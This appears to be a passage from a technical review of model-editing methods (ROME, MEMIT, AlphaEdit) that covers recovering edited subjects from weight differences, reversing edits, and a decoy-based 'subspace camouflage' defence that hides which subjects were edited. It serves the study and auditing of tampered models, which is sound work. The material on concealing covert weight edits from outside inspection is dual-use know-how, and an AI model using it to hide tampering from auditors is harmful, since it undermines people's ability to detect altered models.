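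No published study seems to have tried these fine-tuning readers on facts inserted by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. In the closest test, Goel and colleagues recovered news headlines from models fine-tuned on 100 stories about each headline, with an average score of 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. Their topic adapter scored only 1.25 on these models, so success on one kind of change is weak evidence about another. Later readers may generalize better. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that their reader works on models fine-tuned very differently from those in its training set. *LoRAcles* describes readers trained on up to 100,000 adapters, though they are prone to hallucination. But *WaXup* (2026) calls an earlier method of this type fragile when the models it reads differ from its training examples. Testing these readers on edits should be fairly easy, because a ROME edit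 already has the form of a rank-one adapter on a single matrix.

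## Undoing edits as a test of what was recovered

Anyone with both sets of weights can undo an edit by subtracting ΔW, even without knowing what the edit was about. Undoing edits is harder, and more informative, when removing one edit from a batch while keeping the others, or when the original weights are missing.

### Removing one edit from a batch

Suppose an update contains 100 corrections and a user objects to one of them. The user has both sets of weights, has identified all the edited subjects and has computed their keys. They now need a row vector that responds to one edited key and ignores the others. The rows of this matrix do that:

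D = G⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Here G = KᵀC⁻¹K, as before. Multiplying D by K gives G⁻¹G, which is the identity matrix. Row i of D, written dᵢᵀ, therefore gives 1 when multiplied by kᵢ and 0 when multiplied by any other edited key. To undo edit i, the user replaces ΔW with

ΔW − (ΔWkᵢ)dᵢᵀ

For the key kᵢ, the second term equals ΔWkᵢ and cancels the first, so the matrix's output returns to its original value. For every other edited key, the second term is zero, so the shift does not change.

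Of the many row vectors that meet these conditions, this one has the smallest mean squared response to ordinary keys, so the removal disturbs other text as little as possible. For MEMIT, the N pieces (ΔWkᵢ)dᵢᵀ add up to exactly ΔW, so the formula splits the batch into one rank-one piece per fact. The user needs C only up to scale, because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change D. For AlphaEdit's first update, P replaces C⁻¹.

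The removal cancels the shift for one subject but leaves that edit's effect on other subjects in the batch. In the earlier example with the keys (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), d₁ is (0.667, 0.333, −0.667), and the batch shifts the second subject's output by 0.174r₁ + 0.609r₂. Removing the first edit keeps this whole shift, including the part from r₁. If the editor had never inserted the first fact, the shift would have been 0.667r₂. To get that result, the user would have to unmix the residuals and recompute the update, which does require the correct scale of C.

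Similar keys make the removal unstable. Suppose C is the identity matrix and the two edited keys are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A row that gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second must be (1, −10), which magnifies differences in the second coordinate tenfold. If the first subject's key in an actual prompt is (1, 0.02) instead of (1, 0), it equals 0.8 times the first estimated key plus 0.2 times the second. The removal then leaves 20% of the second subject's shift in the first subject's output. With (0, 1) as the second key, the same error would leave only 2%. A large d also responds more strongly to ordinary text, so the removal does more damage elsewhere.

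The formula fails when two edits concern the same subject and therefore share a key. The matrix then receives the same input whichever fact the question is about, so no change to it that depends only on the key could work. The user would have to split the output shift into two parts.

MEMIT changes several layers, and removing an edit from one layer changes the keys at the next. The user should therefore start at the shallowest edited layer and recompute the keys after each removal.

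### Measured attempts at selective reversal

No published study seems to have tested this formula. The closest experiments are by Jiang and colleagues, who learned gates on the singular vectors of the edited matrix and assumed the original model was unavailable. They inserted 100 facts, then tried to reverse 50 and keep the other 50. In place of the original model, they used the edited model with its leading singular components deleted.

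They compared the gates with a simpler approach that uses AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the stand-in's predictions. The table shows results for MEMIT edits. "Kept" is the percentage of the other 50 facts for which the model's top next token still matched the edited model's. "Reversed" is the percentage of the chosen facts for which that token matched the original model's.

| Model and data set | Kept, gates | Kept, re-editing | Reversed, gates | Reversed, re-editing |
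|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 84 | 90 | 82 | 79 |
| Mistral (7B), CounterFact | 70 | 84 | 62 | 65 |
| Llama 3 (8B), CounterFact | 55 | 77 | 59 | 59 |
| Mistral (7B), zsRE | 85 | 56 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama 3 (8B), zsRE | 49 | 47 | 47 | 38 |

On CounterFact, re-editing kept more of the facts than the gates did on all three models, and it reversed about as many. The gates did better on zsRE, but on Llama 3 they still changed the answers to about half of the facts they should have kept. These results give only limited support to Jiang and colleagues' hypothesis that different edits occupy separable entries of the singular vectors.

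Part of the difficulty comes from not having the original weights. The stand-in matched the original model on only 61% of the chosen CounterFact facts for Llama 3, and neither method could be expected to do much better than the stand-in it was aiming for. A user with both sets of weights wouldn't have this limit. With accurate keys, the formula should also preserve the other edits almost perfectly. One could test this by running the formula on the same batches twice, once with the editor's exact keys and once with keys from a generic template.

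A developer who keeps records of edits can undo them without working out from the weights what each edit did. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that caches its edits, so it can remove an old one before writing a new answer to the same question. The method in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives each edit its own entry in a routing table. In the paper's zsRE examples, deleting an entry brought back the base model's prediction and left the other edits in place.

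### Undoing an edit without the original weights

Youssef and colleagues' method is for a defender who has only the edited matrix. It takes the matrix's singular value decomposition and rebuilds the matrix without its k largest components. This bottom-rank approximation requires no training and no information about the edit, though the defender must know which matrix to change. It relies on the edit being strong enough to dominate the largest components.

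A two-dimensional example shows when this works. Suppose the original matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and an edit adds 10 to the second entry. The largest component of the edited matrix is 11, in the second dimension, and deleting it removes both the edit and the original 1. If the edit had added only 0.5, the largest component would still be the original 2, so deleting it would damage the matrix and leave the edit in place.

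Real edits fall between these cases. Youssef and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the rows of each component and the rows of the ROME update. For the largest component in GPT-2 XL, it was 0.98, so the edit almost entirely determined that component's direction. It was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the next three components were more similar to the update than the largest one was.

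They then tried to reverse 310 single-fact ROME edits from 31 CounterFact relations. An edit counts as reversed if the model's next token matches the original model's. The KL divergence in the last column compares the original model's next-token distribution with the edited model's, before and after the reversal.

| Model | Reversed, k = 1 | Reversed, best k | Target object remains, best k | KL divergence |
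|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% (k = 11) | 1% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (k = 14) | 2% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5% | 80% (k = 15) | 6% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32% | 63% (k = 13) | 26% | 8.99 → 1.62 |

The best k is selected on the same 310 edits, and finding it requires the original model's answers, which the defender doesn't have. But the choice hardly matters once k is large enough. Using k = 15 for all four models would lower the reversal rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

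Removing the target object is easier than restoring the original one, because removal only requires some other token to score higher than the target. Restoration requires one particular token to score higher than all others in the vocabulary, even though the deleted components also contained part of the original matrix. For about 14% of the edits on Llama 3, the model outputs neither the target's first token nor the original next token. One edit changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship to Belgium. The reversal removed Belgium, but the model output "the United States" where the original had output "Canada". On Qwen2.5, the edit often survived the reversal. For example, the model still output Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

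The reversal rate also counts cases where the model doesn't give the correct old fact, because many of the original continuations don't contain it. For example, one edit changed Bruce Fairbairn's place of death to London, but the original model completes "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of". The reversed model does the same, which counts as a success although it doesn't reveal where he died.

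To check for wider damage, Youssef and colleagues tested Llama 3 on six benchmarks, including MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and tests of grammar, paraphrase and sentiment. The reversed models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. Without a comparison to the original model, this shows only that deleting 15 components did no further harm, not that it restored the original abilities. The fall in KL divergence is better evidence of restoration, but it was measured only on prompts about the edited facts.

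Single edits made with other methods were generally harder to reverse. For MEND, deleting one component reversed more than 70% of the edits on both GPT models, and deleting more didn't help. For MEMIT, the best reversal rates were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit required much larger deletions, with the best results at k = 475 on GPT-2 XL (81%) and k = 2,162 on Llama 3 (64%). The Llama 3 matrices have at most 4,096 components each, so this deletes more than half of the components in every edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection makes edits less prominent in the top components. The benchmark check covered only ROME with k = 15, so it can't show whether a model remains useful after such a large deletion. The study also covers batches and sequences of edits, where the number of facts matters.

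The deletions can also help detect tampering. Youssef and colleagues gave the models 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages and counted how many different continuations each passage produced as k went from 0 to 15. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. A defender could therefore look for a matrix where deleting the largest components changes the model's continuations of ordinary text more than usual.

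### One mask for many edits

Bottom-rank approximation computes a new set of components for each edited matrix. Holmov and colleagues instead looked for a fixed set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They trained a binary mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same shape as the edited matrix, and zeroed each weight where the mask had a zero.

For ROME, one mask per model was trained on 3,000 separate CounterFact edits from ten relations. The training objective favours the original object over the target, keeps predictions close to the original model's, and penalises removing more than 10% of the weights. Each mask was then tested on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, the mask was trained on one layer of a model with 1,000 simultaneous edits and tested on a different set of 1,000.

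| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Original preferred, training edits | Original preferred, test edits | Same top token as original model, test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
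| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The paper's abstract summarizes these results as 80% of training edits and over 70% of test edits reversed, which slightly overstates the result for ROME on Qwen2.5. On ten relations missing from training, the ROME masks reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2.

Since one mask works for unrelated facts, the edits must depend on some of the same weights. Holmov and colleagues propose that edits succeed through overattention, in which the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal and attention in later layers passes it on at the expense of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score from 0.13 to 4.55. The mask removed this spike and reduced the later attention contributions, while the contributions of later MLPs changed little. Keeping the mask in place during editing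 reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

That fall supports a shared mechanism, but Holmov and colleagues go too far in calling the mechanism necessary. More than a third of the edits succeeded without the masked weights, so other routes must exist. The result could also have a simpler explanation in the update formula. Different subjects' keys probably share a large common component, and every ROME update in a given model uses the same C. A mask that fits these regularities could weaken many edits at once, and the change in attention could simply follow from that.

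In GPT-2 XL, the average change from editing was about a tenth as large at the masked positions as over the whole matrix, so the mask doesn't just remove the largest changes. Someone with both sets of weights could instead set the 30% of weights that changed most to zero. Doing this made the model prefer the original object for over 90% of edits. The learned mask removes fewer weights, but training it requires the original model and the original objects. As with EditScope, a defender who can get that model could restore the old matrix.

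The mask also changes the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. On GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. On Llama 3.2, MEMIT edits raised it from 9.46 to 10.78, and the mask raised it further to 12.53. The mask can therefore restore the answer to an edited question while moving the model further from its original behaviour on other text.

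Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* reaches a similar conclusion after recovering old answers without changing any weights. This is less surprising given that editing adds a low-rank matrix to a few layers and leaves all the other weights unchanged.

### Editing the old answer back in

Someone who knows the whole fact can try to undo an edit by making a second one with the original and target objects swapped. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. They compared the original, edited and reverted models, using CounterFact edits made with ROME and MEMIT.

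In the table, "original preferred" is the percentage of editing prompts for which the reverted model gives the original object a higher probability than the target. The last two columns show how often the model prefers the correct answer on prompts about similar subjects.

| Method and model | Original preferred after revert | Similar subjects, edited | Similar subjects, reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
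| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 98.9% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

The first column is too high for a near-perfect reversal, which would also bring back the 22% or so of cases in which unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the false object. The study's "original object" is the true answer listed in the data set, and the second edit teaches the model that answer whether or not the model gave it before.

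The study's test of ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-J shows the same problem more clearly. After the first edit, the model preferred the correct answer for only 10% of the similar subjects. After the second, it did so for 99%, well above the figures for ROME and MEMIT. The similar subjects share the true object of the edited fact, so if that object is French, a model that has learned to output "French" for almost everyone will score very well on them. The model's average perplexity rose from 4% above the original model's to 10% above, so the second edit moved it further from its starting point.

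Under ROME's formula, a second edit isn't an exact inverse because it uses the same key and the same C as the first but optimises a new value vector for the original object. If the editor used the old output Wk as the value instead, the residual would be exactly −r and the second update would be −ΔW, but computing Wk requires the original matrix.

Caddeo and colleagues likewise conclude that reverting restores the preference for the fact without fully restoring the model's behaviour. With ROME, the median change in perplexity after reverting was below 0.1%, but perplexity rose above 1,000 in four of 1,000 cases. In the worst case on GPT-J, it reached about 1.2 million times its original value. No such collapse occurred with MEMIT.

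The four subjects were Chicago, Arthur, Moscow and Bay. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that facts about locations and twin cities are connected to many other facts. Another possible cause is that each subject is a single word at the start of its prompt, where its key may differ greatly from the one ROME computes with random prefixes before the subject.

### What someone must know to undo an edit

Reversing an edit doesn't prove that someone knows what it inserted. Subtraction and bottom-rank approximation use no part of the fact, and Holmov and colleagues' mask is the same for every edit. The selective formula requires the edited subjects, but not the relation or either object. An inverse edit requires the whole fact, but the user supplies it, so its success isn't evidence of recovery.

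Selective removal can't even confirm that the user has the right subject, because the formula cancels the effect of ΔW on any key the user enters. An unedited name also returns to its original output. The rank of the remaining update is a better check. It drops by one if the subject was edited and stays the same if the name's key lies outside the key space. This is the projection test in another form, and it depends just as much on accurate keys.

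However, a successful reversal gives a defender without the old weights something close to the original model. If they know the right question, they can ask the reversed model for the original object, though the answer may be wrong. Otherwise, they could compare the edited and reversed models' answers to many questions, as Sun and colleagues do with the edited model and the actual original.

The deleted components might also identify the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component closely resembles the missing ΔW, so a defender could multiply it by an estimate of C and rank candidate names by their projection scores. However, the similarity of 0.98 describes only the component's rows, and the multiplication could amplify small errors. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it should be harder on Llama 3, where the edit is spread over several components.

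## How recovery changes as the number of edits grows

A developer may change one fact or several thousand before releasing new weights. Sun and colleagues varied the number of edits by using batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts, and by applying up to ten batches of 100 one after another.

### Subjects in batches of 10 to 100

Batch size hardly affected recovery by an outsider with both sets of weights. Across the three models and both data sets, with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, recall at N was 0.98 to 1.00 for 10 edits, 0.93 to 0.99 for 50, and 0.94 to 0.99 for 100.

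The output-only search, which compares the two models' answers to one generic question per name, did much worse on larger batches:

| Model and data set | MEMIT, 10 | MEMIT, 50 | MEMIT, 100 | AlphaEdit, 10 | AlphaEdit, 50 | AlphaEdit, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
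| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The range of 0.43 to 0.55 that the paper's text gives for 100 edits covers only AlphaEdit on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On GPT-J, the search still found 86 to 96% of the subjects.

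The falls in recall understate the effect of extra edits, because a larger N makes this test easier in one respect. Suppose 20 unedited names always showed a large divergence, whatever the editor did. They could fill a list of 10 names, but only a fifth of a list of 100. So if extra edits had no effect on how far each name's answers moved, recall would rise with N. It fell, so the extra edits make edited and unedited names harder to tell apart.

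### Why outputs blur before the key space does

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that changes to the outputs overlap in larger batches. The update formula shows how this could happen. For an unedited name with key x, the edited matrix's output shifts by

ΔWx = R(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹x

Each edit adds some of its residual, depending on how much its key overlaps with x. If the residuals point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total shift grows roughly as √N. If many of them point the same way, perhaps because the edits all insert cities or languages, the shift can grow almost in proportion to N.

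The key space doesn't have this problem. An edited key stays inside it no matter how many other edits there are, and the directions of the residuals don't matter as long as the residuals are independent. Adding edits raises the scores of unedited names without lowering those of edited ones.

The output search also starts with a weaker signal because it relies on edits leaking into unrelated questions, and some edits leak more than others. Unedited names outrank the subjects of weakly leaking edits first. In the weight-based search, every edited subject should score close to 1, whichever relation the editor changed.

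Some evidence suggests that edits cause fewer collateral changes in models where recovery works better. Fang and colleagues measured how often a model still preferred the true answer on CounterFact prompts about similar, unedited subjects. After 2,000 sequential MEMIT edits, this rate fell from 89% to 52% on Llama 3 and from 83% to 64% on GPT-J. With AlphaEdit, it fell to 68% on Llama 3 and 75% on GPT-J. GPT-J was less disturbed with both methods, which fits its better results in the output search. However, the output search finds fewer AlphaEdit edits than MEMIT edits on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, even though AlphaEdit disturbs other subjects less. Perhaps AlphaEdit's edits also have less effect on unrelated questions about the edited subject, which would weaken the signal as well as the noise.

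### Relations in larger batches

Finding the relation depends much less on batch size. The table shows how often the true template was among the 20 highest-ranked of 1,000.

| Model and data set | MEMIT, 10 | MEMIT, 50 | MEMIT, 100 | AlphaEdit, 10 | AlphaEdit, 50 | AlphaEdit, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
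| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

This stage holds up where the output search for subjects fails, although both use only the models' outputs, because this stage compares questions about one subject. Other edits in the batch shift that subject's output in roughly the same way whichever template the outsider tries, but the editor made the model nearly certain of its answer to one of them. The number of competing templates also stays at 1,000 as the batch grows.

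The zsRE results fall in most rows, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. Each 10-edit cell covers only 50 edits in total. The largest late drop, from 0.57 to 0.42 for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.21 among the five 50-edit runs.

### Several updates in a row

Suppose a developer applies ten updates before publishing, so an outsider has only the first and last versions. The difference between them is the sum of ten matrices, one for each update. Summing them does not scramble the key space, at least at the shallowest edited layer.

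In later updates, an editor can protect earlier edits by including their keys in the formula. Let K_a hold all the keys up to and including the current batch, whose own keys and residuals are K_t and R_t. The sequential version of MEMIT that Fang and colleagues give is then

ΔW_t = R_t K_tᵀ(C + K_aK_aᵀ)⁻¹

The identity used for a single batch also gives

K_aᵀ(C + K_aK_aᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + K_aᵀC⁻¹K_a)⁻¹K_aᵀC⁻¹

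The rows of K_tᵀ are also rows of K_aᵀ, so every row of ΔW_tC is a linear combination of keys the editor has used so far. When we add up the updates, the rows still lie in the span of all the edited keys, and they span all of it if all the residuals are independent. The same argument works for AlphaEdit with P in place of C⁻¹.

This argument depends on each subject's key staying the same throughout. Keys do stay the same at the shallowest edited layer, because the editor changes nothing below that layer. The outsider can therefore compute every candidate's key from the original model, regardless of which update changed that subject.

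Recovery is harder at deeper layers, because editing one layer changes the keys at the next. After a single batch, an outsider could still get the right keys for layer 4 of GPT-J by running the edited model, since MEMIT finishes editing layer 3 before it computes them. After ten batches, the edited model gives the right layer-4 keys only for the last batch. Computing the earlier keys would require the intermediate versions of layer 3, which the developer never published.

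Sun and colleagues' results agree with the derivation for the shallowest layer. They summed two to ten updates of 100 facts each and returned as many names as there were edits. On CounterFact, recall was 0.96 to 0.97 for GPT-J, 0.98 to 0.99 for Llama 3 and 0.94 to 0.96 for Qwen2.5. On zsRE, recall was at least 0.98 throughout, and 1.00 for every model and both methods with four or more updates.

The summed weight difference doesn't reveal the order of the edits. One batch of 1,000 facts with suitable residuals could produce the same difference as ten batches of 100.

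The weight difference also hides repeated edits to one subject. If a developer edits the model to place Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow and later in Lisbon, both edits use roughly the same key, and the difference contains only their combined effect. The outsider can identify the university and query the two models for the original and final answers, but may not be able to recover Glasgow. An edit that the developer exactly cancels before release leaves no trace. An inexact cancellation, such as a second ROME edit with the old answer as its target, leaves a small remainder along the subject's key, which would expose the subject unless rounding erased it.

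### How hard was the test with 1,000 edits?

Sun and colleagues don't state the size of the candidate pool in the sequential test. If they used their default pool of 2,000 names, ten updates could edit half of it, and a random list of 1,000 names would have a recall of 0.50.

For MEMIT on Qwen2.5 with CounterFact, a recall of 0.95 would then mean that the attack missed 50 edited subjects and listed 50 of the 1,000 unedited names, or 5%. With a single batch of 100 edits, it listed six of the 1,900 unedited names, or 0.3%. This increase doesn't prove that the separation between names got worse, since the attack lists a wrong name for every subject it misses. But the test provides little evidence about large pools. Among ten million unedited names, a false-match rate of 0.01% would produce 1,000 wrong names, as many as there were edits.

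It also isn't clear whether the same fact could appear in more than one batch. If Sun and colleagues drew each batch independently, ten batches would contain only about 800 different records. A list of 1,000 names could then include every correct name and still have room for about 200 wrong ones, which might explain why recall on zsRE reached 1.00. Repeating the sequential test with the IMDb names and no overlap between batches would answer both questions.

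### More edits than the matrix has outputs

The rank of ΔW can't exceed the smaller dimension of the edited matrix, which in these models is the output width (4,096 for GPT-J and Llama 3). Once there are more edits than that, an outsider can no longer count them or recover the full key space.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, so this is a realistic possibility. Such edits can succeed because they mainly need independent keys, and GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions. The number of edits the matrix can hold therefore depends on its input width, but an outsider can count only as many as its smaller output width allows.

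For 10,000 edits, the attack would take the rank, at most 4,096, as the number of edits and return that many names. Its recall couldn't exceed 41%, even if every name were right. An outsider who learned the true number some other way could ask for a longer list, but the scores would also be less distinct, because the recovered space would have 4,096 of the key space's 10,000 dimensions. If the edited keys were all at right angles to one another, they would score about √(4,096/10,000), or 0.64, instead of 1.

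Unedited names would score higher after a large batch of edits than after a small one. The earlier estimate of the score for a key pointing in a random direction was √(N/d), where N is the number of recovered dimensions and d is the input width. The last three columns of this table are calculations, not test results.

| Model | Input width | Output width (most edits countable) | Random score, 100 edits | Random score, 1,000 edits | Random score at the limit |
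|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,600 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 18,944 | 3,584 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, edited names would score about 0.64 and random directions about 0.50. Random scores vary very little in thousands of dimensions, so that gap might be enough to pick out many of the edited names. The attack might still work, although the theorem no longer guarantees a correct list.

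An outsider might also avoid the limit if the developer publishes a version after each update of 100 facts. The difference between consecutive versions then has a rank of at most 100, and the outsider can attack each difference separately. MEMIT also changes several layers, each with its own recoverable space. Sun and colleagues use only the shallowest of these layers, so averaging a name's scores over several layers might help after a single large batch.

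The limit applies to finding the subjects. Someone who already knows them all can still unmix the residuals, because R = ΔWK(I + G⁻¹) doesn't require the residuals to be independent. But G⁻¹ magnifies errors more as keys crowd together. For random keys of equal length in 16,384 dimensions (after weighting by C⁻¹), the ratio of G's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is about 1.4 with 100 edits, 2.7 with 1,000 and 66 with 10,000. The formula for removing a single edit from a batch also uses G⁻¹, so small errors in the keys would do more harm there too as the number of edits grows. Jiang and colleagues, whose method for selective reversal uses learned gates instead, also expect edits to remain separable only when their number is moderate.

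### Real keys are not random directions

The random scores are too low for actual names. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) compared the keys of 128 facts in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The raw keys did not tend to be at right angles to one another. After whitening, a rescaling by C^(−1/2) that spreads ordinary keys equally across all directions, most pairs were close to right angles, but a long tail of pairs were not.

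If half of every key's squared length lay along one direction common to all names, a modest batch of edits would be enough to put nearly all of that direction into the key space. In Llama 3, an unedited name would then score about 0.71 after 100 edits, 0.73 after 1,000 and 0.80 after 4,096. An edited name would still score 1 if the outsider had its exact key. With a key from a generic template, it would score somewhat less, and this error becomes harder to tolerate as the number of edits grows because unedited names score closer to 1.

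This suggests a change to the attack. Multiplying ΔW by C^(1/2) instead of C gives

ΔWC^(1/2) = R(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC^(−1/2)

The row space is now the span of the whitened edited keys. The outsider would whiten each candidate's key the same way before scoring it, so the directions that all names share would count for less. But whitening could also hurt recovery by magnifying differences between templates that lie along rarely used directions. Sun and colleagues score MEMIT candidates with raw keys, so their results don't show which effect is larger. AlphaEdit's projection already removes the most heavily used directions, which may be one reason its edits are no harder to trace than MEMIT's.

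### Reversing 1,000 edits

Youssef and colleagues tested bottom-rank approximation, which a defender can use without the original weights, on 1,000 facts inserted either in one batch or in ten batches of 100. They removed the k largest components from every edited matrix and left out failed edits. The table shows the highest percentage of edits for which the model's next token matched the original model's, with k in brackets.

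| Method and model | One edit | One batch of 1,000 | Ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | not tested | not tested | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | not tested | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| MEMIT, Mistral (7B) | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | not tested |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

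Where a comparison is possible, increasing the number of edits from one to 1,000 lowers recovery by about eight percentage points for MEMIT and barely changes it for AlphaEdit. How the editor divided the 1,000 facts also makes little difference. Youssef and colleagues conclude that the approach is robust across these settings.

The deletions needed for MEMIT became much larger, though. On Qwen2.5, the best k rose from 33 to 1,065 of the matrix's 3,584 components. On GPT-2 XL, the best result required deleting 750 of 1,600 components, nearly half. The benchmark tests didn't cover deletions this large.

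It is also hard to tell whether the remaining reversals failed because the edit survived or because the deletion removed what the model needed to produce its original answer. It would help to delete the same number of components from the unedited model and check how many of its answers change.

GPT-J is unusual because removing only 105 components gave the best result, even though the update's rank could be as high as 1,000. Most of the update must have remained in the weaker components. Presumably the edits share a few strong directions, and removing those is enough to make many of the edits fail.

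A decoder such as EditScope outputs a single target object. With 1,000 edits in the matrix, its fixed input would activate many of them at once and produce a mixture of their residuals. Reading out individual objects would probably require a separate input for each subject, which the defender would first have to find.

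## A defence that hides edited subjects among decoys

Sun and colleagues propose a defence, called subspace camouflage, for developers who want to edit out private data without exposing whose data it was. An edit only has to shift the matrix's output for the edited subjects' keys, and many different updates produce the same shifts. The ordinary formulas produce an update whose rows expose the key space, so the defence uses a different one.

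### How the decoys enter the update

The editor picks as many decoys as there are edited facts. Decoys are real subjects that have nothing to do with the edits. The editor computes their keys with the generic template, puts them in a matrix K_decoy, and mixes them with the true keys:

K̃ = K + α (‖K‖ / ‖K_decoy‖) K_decoy

The fraction puts the two matrices on the same scale, and α sets the strength of the camouflage. Each column of K̃ is a true key plus a multiple of one decoy's key. Random noise would also change the columns, but decoys give the attacker real names to find instead of those of the edited subjects.

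The new update has to meet two constraints. The rows of ΔW_def C must lie in the column space of K̃, and ΔW_def K must equal ΔWK, so that the edited subjects' outputs shift exactly as before. The first constraint means that ΔW_def = F K̃ᵀC⁻¹ for some matrix F. Substituting this into the second and solving for F gives

ΔW_def = ΔWK (K̃ᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ K̃ᵀC⁻¹

This is the only solution if the matrix in brackets has an inverse. For AlphaEdit, P replaces C⁻¹. At α = 0, the formula returns the original update.

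In the earlier three-dimensional example, C has 1, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1, 0). Suppose the decoy's key is (0, 0, 1) and α is 3. The mixed key is then (1, 1, 4.24), and an outsider who multiplies the update by C recovers this direction. The decoy scores 0.95 and the edited key 0.32. The edited subject's output still shifts by exactly r, but the decoy's shifts by 3.4r. The defence therefore makes the decoy look edited and also changes the model's output for the decoy more than for the real target.

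### How far the true subjects fall in the ranking

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 CounterFact edits and their usual pool of 2,000 names. In the table, "Rank" is the true subjects' mean position in the attacker's list. "Success" is the share of editing prompts for which the model produces the exact target object. "Decoy facts" is the share of questions about the decoys that the model answers correctly.

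| α | MEMIT, rank | MEMIT, success | MEMIT, decoy facts | AlphaEdit, rank | AlphaEdit, success | AlphaEdit, decoy facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 50.8 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 148.6 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 150.3 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 206.5 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 234.9 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 394.1 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 398.9 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 634.4 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 614.0 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

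The mean rank of the 100 true subjects would be 50.5 if an attack put them all at the top and about 1,000 if the order were random. The defence therefore hides them only partly, even at α = 7.

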